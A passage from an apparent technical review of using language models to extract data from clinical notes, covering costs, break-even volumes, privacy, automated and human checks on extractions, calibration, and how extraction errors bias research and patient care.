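Several published costs are hard to reconcile with the number of tokens involved. Hou and colleagues report that GPT-5 cost about $0.0019 per 1,000 texts on the BC5CDR and DDI2013 corpora. At the batch price they give, $0.625 per million input tokens, that amount would buy about three input tokens per text and no output. A request with 200 input tokens and 50 output tokens would cost about $0.38 per 1,000 texts, 200 times as much.

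The figure makes more sense as the cost of a single text. It would then allow about 350 output tokens, a plausible length for a model that reasons. The same study's figure for medical questions is $0.72 per 100 at the standard price, also less than a cent each.

Far, Ayati and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models can Identify the Presence of MASH*, may have overestimated their costs. They used GPT-4o to find a form of fatty liver disease and two scan measurements in clinic notes, and estimated the cost at about $60 for 6.5 million tokens. GPT-4o's list prices were $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so $60 would mean nearly all the tokens were output. This kind of extraction uses mostly input tokens, so the cost at list prices was probably under $20. The hospital's private platform may have charged more.

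Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, report that using GPT-4 Turbo to look for eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet, cost 50 to 80 cents per patient. A typical note had about 1,900 tokens, which cost 2 cents to read at the model's list price, so the reported amount would pay for reading about 25 to 40 notes per patient. The team may have sent several notes or made several calls for each patient, or the bill may include tests of earlier prompts.

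### Physician hours

Even the higher of these fees are small compared with the cost of a doctor's time. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared manual and model-assisted collection of data on breast cancer surgery at five Korean hospitals. Five surgeons spent about 1,025 hours reading the records of 1,366 patients. Two physicians using Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent about 96 hours on 1,734 other patients, and the team put the model fees at $260, or 15 cents per patient. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost $102,500 by hand and $9,600 with the model.

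The headline 91% reduction in time overstates the model's advantage because the surgeons collected 89 variables per patient and the model collected only 31. Collection took about 30 seconds per variable by hand and 6 seconds with the model, a reduction of roughly 80%. The model also received text that a data warehouse had already gathered, de-identified and sorted by topic, and the hours exclude the work of building that warehouse.

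Reviewers also checked 900 values from each group and found 83 errors in the model's data and none in the surgeons'. Among the 260 patients who had several operations, the model failed to combine the information in 47% of cases. The reviewers checked the surgeons' work against the full records but the model's only against the text it had received, so they could not detect anything missing from that text.

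The fee is probably an estimate, because Kang and colleagues call it an API cost (a charge for access by software), but the physicians pasted the records into the claude.ai website under a subscription.

Small projects may save no labour. Ketchem and colleagues spent about 40 hours retrieving the data and 60 to 80 hours building and refining their system. They also reviewed 300 patients by hand to develop and test it. Manual review takes 15 to 20 minutes per patient, so they could have reviewed another 300 to 480 patients in the 100 to 120 hours of set-up. The system therefore saves time only if a study needs more than about 600 to 780 patients in total. Theirs had 880, including 580 processed by the finished system, so they saved slightly more time than they spent. A manual study would also have needed some of the data retrieval, which would lower the threshold.

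### Break-even volume

The same reasoning applies to the choice between an encoder and a prompted model. The break-even volume is the number of notes above which the encoder costs less in total:

break-even volume = (encoder's fixed cost − prompted model's fixed cost) / (prompted model's cost per note − encoder's cost per note)

Suppose the encoder needs $10,000 of labels, including its test set, and the prompted model needs only a $2,000 test set. If the prompted model costs 1 cent per note and the encoder costs a hundredth of a cent, the encoder becomes cheaper overall after about 808,000 notes ($8,000 / $0.0099). If the prompted model costs 10 cents per note, the encoder becomes cheaper after about 80,000. Both prices are realistic, since the worked example with ten questions came to about 1 cent and extracting every entity and link came to over 10 cents.

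The encoder's own running cost has little effect on the break-even point. Raising it tenfold, to a tenth of a cent per note, moves the first break-even figure only from 808,000 to 889,000 notes. The cost of labels matters much more. If a large model supplies the training labels, as in the Stanford de-identification project, the gap in fixed costs may shrink to the price of some extra engineering. If that engineering costs $1,000, an encoder would pay for itself after about 100,000 notes, though it would also copy the large model's consistent mistakes.

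The calculation applies to one task at a time. A hospital with ten questions about the same 50,000 notes would need labels for all ten to use encoders, while a prompted model could answer them all in one call per note. The encoder also saves money only at high volume. A researcher with 10,000 notes would spend about $2,100 on the prompted model in the first example and $10,000 on the encoder.

The cost of correcting errors can change the answer. Here, each system's cost per note includes its errors per note multiplied by the cost of correcting one. The table uses the fixed costs and the 1-cent price from the first example and assumes that each correction costs $1, or 36 seconds of a physician's time at $100 an hour.

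| Errors per 100 notes: prompted, encoder | Prompted model, cost per note | Encoder, cost per note | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrects errors | $0.010 | $0.0001 | 808,000 |
| 10, 5 | $0.110 | $0.0501 | 134,000 |
| 5, 5 | $0.060 | $0.0501 | 808,000 |
| 3, 5 | $0.040 | $0.0501 | never |

The encoder pays for itself about six times sooner if it makes half as many errors. It never pays for itself if the prompted model makes slightly fewer errors, because the encoder costs more both to build and to run. In the Korean study, the model made about 1.7 errors per patient on the 18 variables checked, so correcting them at $1 each would cost eleven times the model fees.

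The main hospital studies described earlier did not compare the two systems, so it is still unclear which makes fewer errors on a given hospital's notes. The $1 also leaves out the cost of finding the errors, which can be far higher than the cost of fixing them.

### Where the text may go

Hospitals cannot always send patient records to the company with the cheapest model. In the United States, a company that handles identifiable records for a hospital generally has to sign a contract that binds it to federal privacy rules. European law restricts the transfer of health data to other countries. Some research datasets also have rules, such as the i2b2 ban on cloud services mentioned earlier.

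The studies above protected patient privacy in different ways. Ketchem and colleagues removed identifiers and ran GPT-4 Turbo inside the University of Pennsylvania health system's own cloud account. Far and colleagues used a private platform at the University of California, San Francisco, that offered both OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Korean team relied on removing identifiers before pasting the text into a public website. Removing identifiers reduces the risk of exposing a patient but does not eliminate it, since the Stanford models missed some names.

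Controlling where a model runs can add little to the cost. Anthropic charges 10% more to process text only in the United States, which would add about a tenth of a cent for a note that otherwise costs 1.2 cents to process. Hospitals can also buy some models through a cloud company that already stores their data. OpenAI says Amazon bills for OpenAI models on its Bedrock service, where prices may differ.

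The alternative is to run an open model on the hospital's own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 GB of memory and fit on one GPU, while those of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 140 GB and need two A100s. If an A100 costs $2 an hour (an assumed rate), the speeds that Hu, Zuo and colleagues measured give the following costs for extracting all the entities and relations in a note:

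| System | GPU time per note | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 1.7 seconds | 0.09 cents |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 8.9 seconds | 0.5 cents |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 91 seconds (two GPUs) | 5 cents |

Even the 70B model would cost less than half the 13.5 cents estimated for GPT-6 Astra on the same kind of task, before counting the labels and the training. But these costs assume the GPU is always busy. One A100 could process about 3.5 million notes a year with the 8B model. A hospital that paid $17,520 to run that GPU all year but processed only 100,000 notes would pay 17.5 cents per note. Small hospitals can avoid this problem by using an encoder. Hu, Zuo and colleagues have released a version of theirs that runs on an ordinary processor.

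## Checking extractions before they are used

Developers have software reject the extractions it can before a person reviews the rest, which saves reviewers' time. The checks usually run from cheapest to most expensive: format rules, a match against the note, a code lookup, further model calls and finally human review.

### Format and range rules

A program can test whether every field is present, has the right type and holds a permitted value. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, tried this on 30 German outpatient reports about multiple sclerosis. When they asked GPT-4o mini in plain words for a table, it misnamed 113 columns and left out 18 across the 30 outputs. Using the structured output function that model companies provide removed every such error. Specifying data types and allowed answers and giving clearer instructions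 then cut GPT-4o's remaining format errors from eight to one.

These rules cost almost nothing to run, but they check only the form of an extraction, not whether it is correct. Carlisle, Pace and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline*, ran GPT-4 on 1,800 prostate MRI reports at 0.9 cents per report, retrying failed requests up to five times. They report a 100% completion rate, meaning the system returned usable output for every report. They did not measure accuracy in that run and relied on earlier tests of similar reports.

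Range rules catch a wrong value only when it falls outside the allowed range. *Dementia-R1* (2026) describes a model that confused two scales that share the abbreviation "GDS". The Global Deterioration Scale runs from 1 to 7, and the Geriatric Depression Scale goes up to 15 or 30. If the model entered a depression score as a deterioration stage, a range rule would reject a 12 but accept a 5. It would also accept a correct score attached to the wrong visit date, another error that the paper's audit found.

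The schema also needs a separate value for "unknown". Vera Zúñiga (2026, *Unknown is not normal*) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the inputs for six clinical risk scores from 1,200 synthetic emergency notes. Ordinary code then calculated the scores and asked a simulated clinician for any missing fact that could change the result. This put 99.4% of patients in the right risk category. When the code instead treated missing facts as normal, it put 91.2% in the right category and 8.5% in one that was too low. The notes were cleaner than real ones, so both accuracy figures are probably too high.

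### Matching a quotation to the note

In the next check, the model quotes the passage behind each value, and a program searches the note for that quotation. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a prostate cancer study, discards any value whose quotation is not found in the note, ignoring differences in case and spacing. The table shows this rule applied to four wrong outputs from the invented metformin note.

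| Wrong output | Quotation offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | "hypertension" | not in the note, rejected |
| Patient has chest pain | "chest pain" | found, accepted |
| Patient has breast cancer | "had breast cancer" | found, accepted |
| Metformin once daily | "metformin 500 mg" | found, accepted |

The program only compares strings, so it can prove that the quoted words are in the note but not that they mean what the model recorded. Asking the model to quote the whole sentence doesn't fix this, because "No chest pain" is in the note too and still passes the check. The full sentence does make the mistake obvious to a human reviewer, and it includes the negation that a rule such as NegEx looks for.

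Real notes show the same pattern. In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to look for six symptoms and a family history of colorectal cancer in 578 notes from a Dallas health system. Their software compared each quotation with the note, and then the model judged whether the passage supported the finding. These checks flagged 367 of 4,033 answers. The cited text was absent from the note in only eight of these and matched weakly in another 46. In 222, the model judged that the evidence did not support the claim. In one case, the extractor marked abdominal pain as present but correctly quoted a sentence about rectal bleeding. The flags mark possible errors, not confirmed ones, and most of the flagged answers kept their original label after a second look.

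A quotation can also support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, which tested answers to questions about clinical guidelines, Claude Opus 5 gave a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% and partly supported most of the rest. Extracted values are usually simpler than these claims, so quotations should fully support them more often.

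The check would add about 0.4 cents at GPT-6 Astra's batch price, assuming fifteen extra tokens on each of ten answers. Its larger drawback is that it discards correct values when a model tidies the wording as it copies. In the guideline test, only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the check, even though the rule allowed small differences in formatting.

### Looking up codes

Looking up a code in the official list costs almost nothing and catches codes that do not exist, but it misses real codes that are wrong. In an example from *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025), a model assigned M25.561, the code for pain in the right knee, to a patient with pain in the left knee. The error was corrected in a further step, when a model compared the code with nearby codes in the list and chose M25.562.

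### Agreement between runs and between models

Developers can also run the extraction several times, or with several models, and accept only the answers that match. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. A majority vote will be wrong on 2.8% of the questions if the models' errors are independent, but on 10% if all three get the same questions wrong.

Poser and colleagues tried a majority vote among Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini. The individual models differed from the reference on 52 to 60 of 540 values, and the vote differed on 36. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have differed on at most about 17. Roughly half of the excess comes from fields that were difficult for all three models, such as past treatments. The team judged eight of the 36 differences to be real errors, which is 1.48% of the 540 values, compared with an error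 rate of about 2% for neurologists. The 1.48% figure is favourable to the models because the team excluded any value on which no two models agreed and had refined the prompt on the same 30 reports.

Models learn from much of the same text, so they tend to interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way. If "RA" usually means rheumatoid arthritis in that text, three models may all record the disease for a patient who was breathing room air. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models that both guessed wrong at random would choose the same option a third of the time. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same option 97% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models.

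When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%.

Running one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) sampled 50 answers to each of a set of hard science questions. In one comparison, the answers were highly consistent on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Repeated runs expose unstable answers but don't catch a misreading that the model repeats.

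Agreement also depends on how a program compares the answers. *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026) tested four models on extracting details of brain stimulation from 67 trial records. For the part of the brain treated, the models agreed on 48.6% of answers when the wording had to be identical and 97.0% when only the meaning had to match. An exact comparison would have sent about half of these answers to a person unnecessarily. Each additional run or model also adds its full price to the bill.

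### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that receives the note and the extraction and looks for mistakes. Unlike a string match, it can recognise a misread negation. In the study by Hooman and colleagues, the checking and correction steps raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849 and left recall almost unchanged, at 0.702. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 360 to 297. The steps corrected 98 labels and made 35 correct labels wrong.

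The system sent only 61 answers (1.5%) to people for review. Even if all 61 were wrong and the reviewers fixed every one, about 236 errors would remain in the answers it did not send. The same 8-billion-parameter model extracted the answers and judged them, which may explain why it missed so many of its own errors. The judge also had to reread the whole note for each of the seven findings.

LLM judges are much worse at noticing omissions than added or altered text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of clinical notes, one with a single planted error, to test whether judges scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a detection score of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, detection scores were 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

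Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not help. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the source (here, a consultation transcript) and then looked for each one in the note, but most notes with omissions still went undetected. Doing both steps in a single call caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes. Checking each fact separately caught 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms, and cost about ten times as much.

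### Confidence scores

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the values with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

One way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model for one. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tried this with older models on radiology reports. Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69.2% of its answers, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was negligible for every model (0.124 at most).

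The other way is to use the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) scores each entity by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. One doubtful token lowers the score, so probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 give 0.84. GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of official drug labels, where 97.7% of its extractions were right. On chest X-ray reports it was overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.147, against 0.085 for Llama 4 Maverick. Calibration was worst on findings the radiologist had described as uncertain, with ECEs of 0.525 for GPT-4.1 and 0.396 for Llama 4 Maverick.

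Accuracy does not predict calibration either. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 95.7% and 95.0% of questions correctly, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.123 and 0.039. A team can correct the confidence scores with labelled data, as Vera Zúñiga did to reduce the ECE to 0.002, although on synthetic notes. Token probabilities are not available for some of the strongest commercial models.

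### Selective review: a worked example

In selective review, software accepts values above a confidence threshold and a person reviews the rest. Shrestha and Kim aimed for at most 10% errors among the accepted values. They chose the lowest threshold that met this target on half of the extractions from 100 X-ray reports, then tested it on the other half. The table converts their results to 1,000 extracted entities and assumes reviewers correct every error they see.

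| Per 1,000 extracted entities | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 151 | 198 |
| Sent to a person | 196 | 593 |
| Errors caught | 46 | 148 |
| Errors caught if the same number were chosen at random | 30 | 117 |
| Errors left | 105 | 50 |
| Error rate left | 10.5% | 5.0% |

Reviewers catch less than a third of Llama's errors by checking a fifth of its entities, and three quarters of GPT-4.1's errors by checking more than half. In both cases, the threshold catches only modestly more errors than a random sample of the same size would. It also missed its target, since 13.0% of Llama's accepted entities and 12.4% of GPT-4.1's were wrong. A threshold that only just meets a target on one set of labels can easily miss it on the next, so a team should set a stricter threshold than it needs.

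Llama extracted about 26 entities per report, and about five of them would need review at this threshold, so nearly every report would go to a reviewer. Reviewers would save almost no time if they had to read each of those reports in full, so they should be shown only the doubtful entities and the sentences around them.

The threshold also doesn't cover what the model failed to extract. Llama missed 18% of the entities that physicians had marked, or about 190 for every 1,000 it returned, which is more than the number it got wrong. Hooman and colleagues tried to find missed symptoms by flagging the model's uncertain "no" answers, but only 53 of the 571 flagged answers were misses. A second check recovered five of them and created 35 false positives.

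### Whether reviewers notice the mistakes

The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, but people tend to accept what a computer suggests. The clearest measurement of this tendency comes from an experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%.

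Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on data extracted from notes. Reviewers may over-trust AI less there, because they can read the quoted sentence, whereas a mammogram needs interpretation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that adding an explanation does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

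If reviewers accepted one in five of the wrong entities in the worked example, the remaining error rate would rise from 10.5% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.0% to 8.0% for GPT-4.1. Over-trust raises the error rate more for GPT-4.1 because that system relies more on its reviewers.

One remedy is to hide the model's answer until annotators have given their own, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling ordinary text. This keeps the two judgments independent but gives up most of the time saved, so it suits a sample better than the whole dataset. In *CONTEXT-PCa*, a third reviewer settles disagreements between the model and the human annotators from the source documents, without seeing either answer.

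### The inflammatory bowel disease study

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, August 2026) compared manual chart review with review of a model's output. The study recreated part of a research database at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The team developed the prompts on 150 patients and drew 38 others at random for testing, leaving out those with unusually many or few notes. The median test patient had 279 notes.

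MedGemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, ran on the hospital system's own computers and worked in two stages. It first extracted basic facts, such as the type of bowel disease, and returned each value with a quotation and the number of the note it came from. Rules then selected the questions for the second stage, so the model looked for cancer treatment only in patients with cancer. A program merged the answers from different notes. Reviewers saw each value beside a timeline of the relevant notes and could open a note with one click to see the quoted passage highlighted.

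Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each handled 20 patients, ten by hand and ten by correcting the model's output.

| Measure | By hand | Model-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Values matching the reference | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |
| Median time to find the date of diagnosis | 1.08 minutes | 0.22 minutes |

The typical time saved was 5.27 minutes per patient. Time fell most for facts that could be in any of many notes, and did not change significantly for smoking history or type of disease. The paper gives two 95% intervals for the gain in accuracy, 10 to 32 points and 8 to 32 points.

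The manual result is low partly because the reviewers worked so fast. They spent 9.4 minutes on 279 notes, or about two seconds per note, which is too little time to read them. In the Korean breast cancer study described earlier, surgeons spent about 45 minutes per patient, and a check of 900 of their values found no errors. The bowel disease study therefore shows that the model helps people who have little time, but it is weaker evidence about careful manual review.

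It is also unclear whether the reviewers improved on the model. Neuse and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.3% for MedGemma alone, but this average covers 12 fields and counts three of them as zero because the model never returned a value. It averaged 92% on the other nine. The assisted reviewers' 89% covers a different selection of fields, so it isn't directly comparable with the model's accuracy.

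The three empty fields point to a more serious limitation: the interface did not show reviewers when the model had missed a value. Neuse and colleagues want future versions to let reviewers add such values. Another limitation is that the reference answers came from a single clinician. When two reviewers agreed with each other, they matched that clinician 81% of the time according to one part of the paper and 100% according to another.

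### Testing before release

The checks so far apply to one extraction at a time. A change to the model or prompt can alter every extraction, so developers also need to test the whole system before release. *A Deployed Framework for Structured Clinical Extraction from Multi-Turn Health Conversations* (Gupta, Mbatuegwu and colleagues, 2027) describes how the non-profit Audere does this for software that turns chatbot conversations into records for four HIV programmes in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The programmes have served more than 170,000 people.

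The team first compared candidate models on 398 conversations that counsellors and clinicians had annotated. The new model and the one already in use were nearly tied overall, but scores on the most critical fields showed that the new model more often left out a person's HIV status. When the team reran the comparison under a later configuration, the older model did worse on the critical fields than before, while the new model remained stable and moved ahead. The overall score again did not show the difference.

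Before a release, the team runs 134 scripted scenarios on the complete production system. It runs them repeatedly because a fault that appears in one run out of ten has a 90% chance of going undetected in a single run and a 59% chance of going undetected in five. Ordinary code checks the contents of the records, and a model judges only behaviour that depends on the conversation.

The backup model, which is from another company, takes over when the main model fails. Its pass rate on these tests was 8.4 percentage points lower, and it recorded an unsupported HIV status 20 times, compared with once for the main model. The team also audited the model that acted as judge and found faults in it, in the evidence it received and in some of the test specifications. Correcting these faults did not change the ranking of the models.

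Because the tests cover the complete configuration, teams should rerun all of them whenever the model version, prompt or schema changes. Tests run only at releases would miss changes that a company makes to a model without renaming it. Teams can reduce that risk by requesting a dated version, as Poser and colleagues did with claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, and by rerunning the test scenarios on a schedule.

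## What extraction errors do in research and patient care

Errors that checks miss end up in research datasets, lists of patients for staff to follow up, and records that clinicians read. Which errors do the most damage depends on how the extracted information is used.

### Counting and comparing patients

Suppose a model searches the notes of 1,000 patients for a condition, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

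| True prevalence | True cases found | False cases | Prevalence in the extracted data | Flagged patients who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 | 13.5% | two in three |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | about 50 | 5.9% | about one in six |

False cases come from patients without the condition, so they make up a larger share of flagged patients when the condition is rare. At 1% prevalence, the extracted data would contain almost six times the true number of cases.

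False cases also make groups look more alike. Suppose 20% of patients on a drug have a condition and 10% of other patients do, so the true risk ratio is 2.0. If the model's error rates are the same in both groups, the extracted data would show 22% and 13.5%, a ratio of 1.63. Missed cases cause almost none of this shrinkage. With perfect specificity, the model would find 18% and 9%, and the ratio would still be 2.0. With perfect sensitivity and the same false-positive rate, the ratio would be 1.66.

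A false case looks like any other row in the finished dataset, so analysts are unlikely to notice it. They are more likely to notice a wrong total if they can compare it with an independent source, such as a national registry.

Registries also need dates and times, which models extract less accurately than yes-or-no facts. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the harder questions that American hospitals answer for a national cardiac registry, and Claude Haiku 3.5 on the simpler ones. Two certified abstractors, who had not seen the models' answers, agreed with each other about 98% of the time on the same 25 patients. The models averaged 96% on questions about drugs and events and 62% on the four questions about timing. They gave the right arrival time for only 20% of patients.

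About 9% of the models' answers were wrong, or roughly 15 per patient. Although prompted to decline when unsure, the models declined only 1% of the time. Carta Healthcare, which employs abstractors, ran the study.

Hospitals use these registries for quality reporting, so a wrong arrival time could make a hospital look faster or slower at treating patients than it is. Software can reject a discharge that comes before the arrival, but a time that is wrong by an hour looks normal.

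### When errors differ between groups

Error rates that differ between groups can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition whether or not they take a drug, and the model's sensitivity is 0.90 in both groups. If specificity is 0.95 for patients not on the drug and 0.92 for those on it, perhaps because their notes are longer, the model would label 13.5% of the first group and 16.2% of the second as having the condition, and the drug would appear to raise the risk by a fifth.

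In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of 10,000 patients in which a new antibiotic raises the risk of a side effect. The true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, an odds ratio of 2.7. They then replaced the true labels with labels from three imaginary AI annotators.

| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 (1.9) |
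| Misses 25% of side effects on the new drug, 1% on the comparator | 93.6% | 0.37 (1.4) |
| Misses 3% on the new drug, 30% on the comparator | 93.8% | 1.43 (4.2) |

A team that chose its model by accuracy would reject the first annotator, even though its estimate is better than the second's and about as good as the third's. Yang and Wang also reanalysed a real trial of a literacy programme, in which people had scored children's essays. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with the human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with scores from eight language models.

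*Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (Xie, Simpson and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,026 patients on immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can lead the immune system to attack healthy organs. The study asked whether patients with an existing autoimmune disease had more of these side effects. The hazard ratio was 1.53 (95% interval 1.12 to 2.09) using diagnosis codes, a clear increase in risk, but 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29) using chart review of the same patients, no clear difference.

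The codes agreed with chart review on autoimmune disease for 92.2% of patients, the same rate as answering "no" for everyone. Only about 21 of the 80 patients with an autoimmune disease had a code for it, and about 21 others had a code without the disease. The codes for side effects had a specificity of 33%. The false association may have arisen because some clinicians code more thoroughly than others, so their patients have more codes of both kinds. A good language model would probably make fewer errors than these codes, but it could produce the same kind of bias if it were more accurate on detailed notes.

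### Which patients and hospitals get more errors

In the German study, GPT-5's scores for other illnesses were exactly right far more often for healthy patients than for the sickest, which puts sicker patients at risk. Older patients may also be at risk. *Fairness by design*, a study of cancer records by the company Flatiron Health, found that the model's recall for diagnoses was lower for patients aged 75 and over than for those aged 50 to 64. Recall was higher for Black patients than for White patients, and survival estimates barely changed.

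Small models may perform less evenly across demographic groups than large ones. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women, while a 3-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Some of the groups were very small, so the gap may be due to chance.

Accuracy can also change between hospitals. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, fine-tuned two older Llama models to find COVID-19 symptoms, mostly in notes from Minnesota. On notes supplied by the Mayo Clinic, Llama 2 13B's F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while Llama 3 8B's rose from 0.62 to 0.68. A rule-based system beat both models on both sets of notes and generally did better across race and gender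 groups.

On the tumour reports described earlier, accuracy was also lower in Dutch than in English, so a study that pooled reports from Dutch and English hospitals would have more errors in the Dutch data. Spaanderman and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.76 on Czech sarcoma reports, close to the human annotators' agreement of 0.78.

Many teams cannot check whether errors are more common in some patient groups. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, the organisations that controlled the data did not let the researchers link notes to patient identifiers, for privacy reasons, so the researchers could not compare accuracy by age, ethnicity or deprivation.

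### Analyses run on model-extracted and hand-extracted data

Most of the direct comparisons come from Flatiron Health, which supplies cancer data to researchers. Mbah, Ho and colleagues (*Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data*) studied racial and social inequities in metastatic breast cancer. Ward, Qian and colleagues (*Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*) and Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues (*Extending the Validation of Accuracy*) studied prostate cancer survival in the United States and the United Kingdom.

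| Study | Result | Model-extracted | Hand-extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mbah and colleagues | Hazard ratio for death, Black versus White patients | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Mbah and colleagues | Hazard ratio for biomarker testing, Black versus White patients | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ward and colleagues | Median survival, hormone-blocking drugs | 25.3 months | 24.4 months |
| Ward and colleagues | Median survival, PARP inhibitors | 15.8 months | 15.9 months |
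| Lhoste and colleagues | Median survival, hormone-blocking drugs | 44.8 months | 42.3 months |
| Lhoste and colleagues | Median survival, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 months | 37.0 months |

None of these differences would change a study's conclusion. Mbah and colleagues report six pairs of hazard ratios. The model-extracted estimate is closer to no effect in three pairs and further from it in the other three, so there is no sign that extraction errors consistently moved the estimates toward no effect.

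The comparisons are less strict than they look, though. The two breast cancer cohorts were of different sizes (25,055 and 8,530 patients), so differences between the patients could hide extraction errors or be mistaken for them. A model probably did not extract race, neighbourhood or date of death from the notes, which makes these analyses easier to reproduce than ones that depend on a date the model has to find in the text. Every author works for Flatiron.

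Lhoste and colleagues also compared the model-extracted data with the national cancer registry. The share of patients with metastatic disease at diagnosis in 2021 was 18.6% in the extracted data and 16.4% in the registry. One-year survival at stage IV was 85.4% in the extracted data and 84.3% in the registry.

The date a cancer progresses is harder to extract than a date of death because it has to come from the notes. Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025) reports that in another Flatiron study, data extracted by a Claude-based model gave nearly the same progression-free survival as data extracted by human abstractors across 14 cancer types.

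Flatiron Health's *Can you trust real world data extracted by a large language model* gives two reasons for rerunning whole analyses. Accuracy on a variable may be lower for some groups or drugs than for the whole cohort, and small errors can accumulate across variables. If an analysis needs five fields that are each 95% accurate, and the errors are independent, all five will be correct for only about 77% of patients.

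There is little evidence from outside the company. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, survival curves from extracted and true data were almost identical, but the data came from 160 synthetic patient letters. Far and colleagues used liver measurements extracted by GPT-4o to predict death or liver failure, but did not repeat the prediction with hand-checked values. Doing so would probably have changed little, since manual review found only one wrong liver stiffness value among 149 patients.

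### Finding patients

False cases do less harm in a list of possible patients because someone usually checks it. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are eligible for a trial. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the model would flag 585 patients, 90 of them eligible. At five minutes per chart, trial staff could check the list in about 49 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000 charts. Missing eligible patients is the more serious error, because staff would not open the charts of the ten who are not on the list.

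Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, used GPT-4 Turbo to find patients who had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility. These patients often carry drug-resistant bacteria, so hospitals want to screen them on arrival. Wrongly flagging a patient leads to an unnecessary test, while missing one may let the bacteria spread. At 12 Maryland hospitals, the structured field that records where a patient came from identified only 25 of the 76 patients reviewers found in the notes.

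At Johns Hopkins, human reviewers put the prevalence at 4.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%, but only 40% of the patients it flagged were true cases according to the reviewers. A revised prompt raised this to 52%, with 41 false positives. The team reread those 41 notes and found that the model had been right about 35 of them.

With these corrections, about 93% of the flagged patients were true cases, and the prevalence was at least 7.6%. The reviewers had missed about four in ten of the known cases. Goodman and colleagues did not adjust their official figures because they had reread only the notes where the model and reviewers disagreed.

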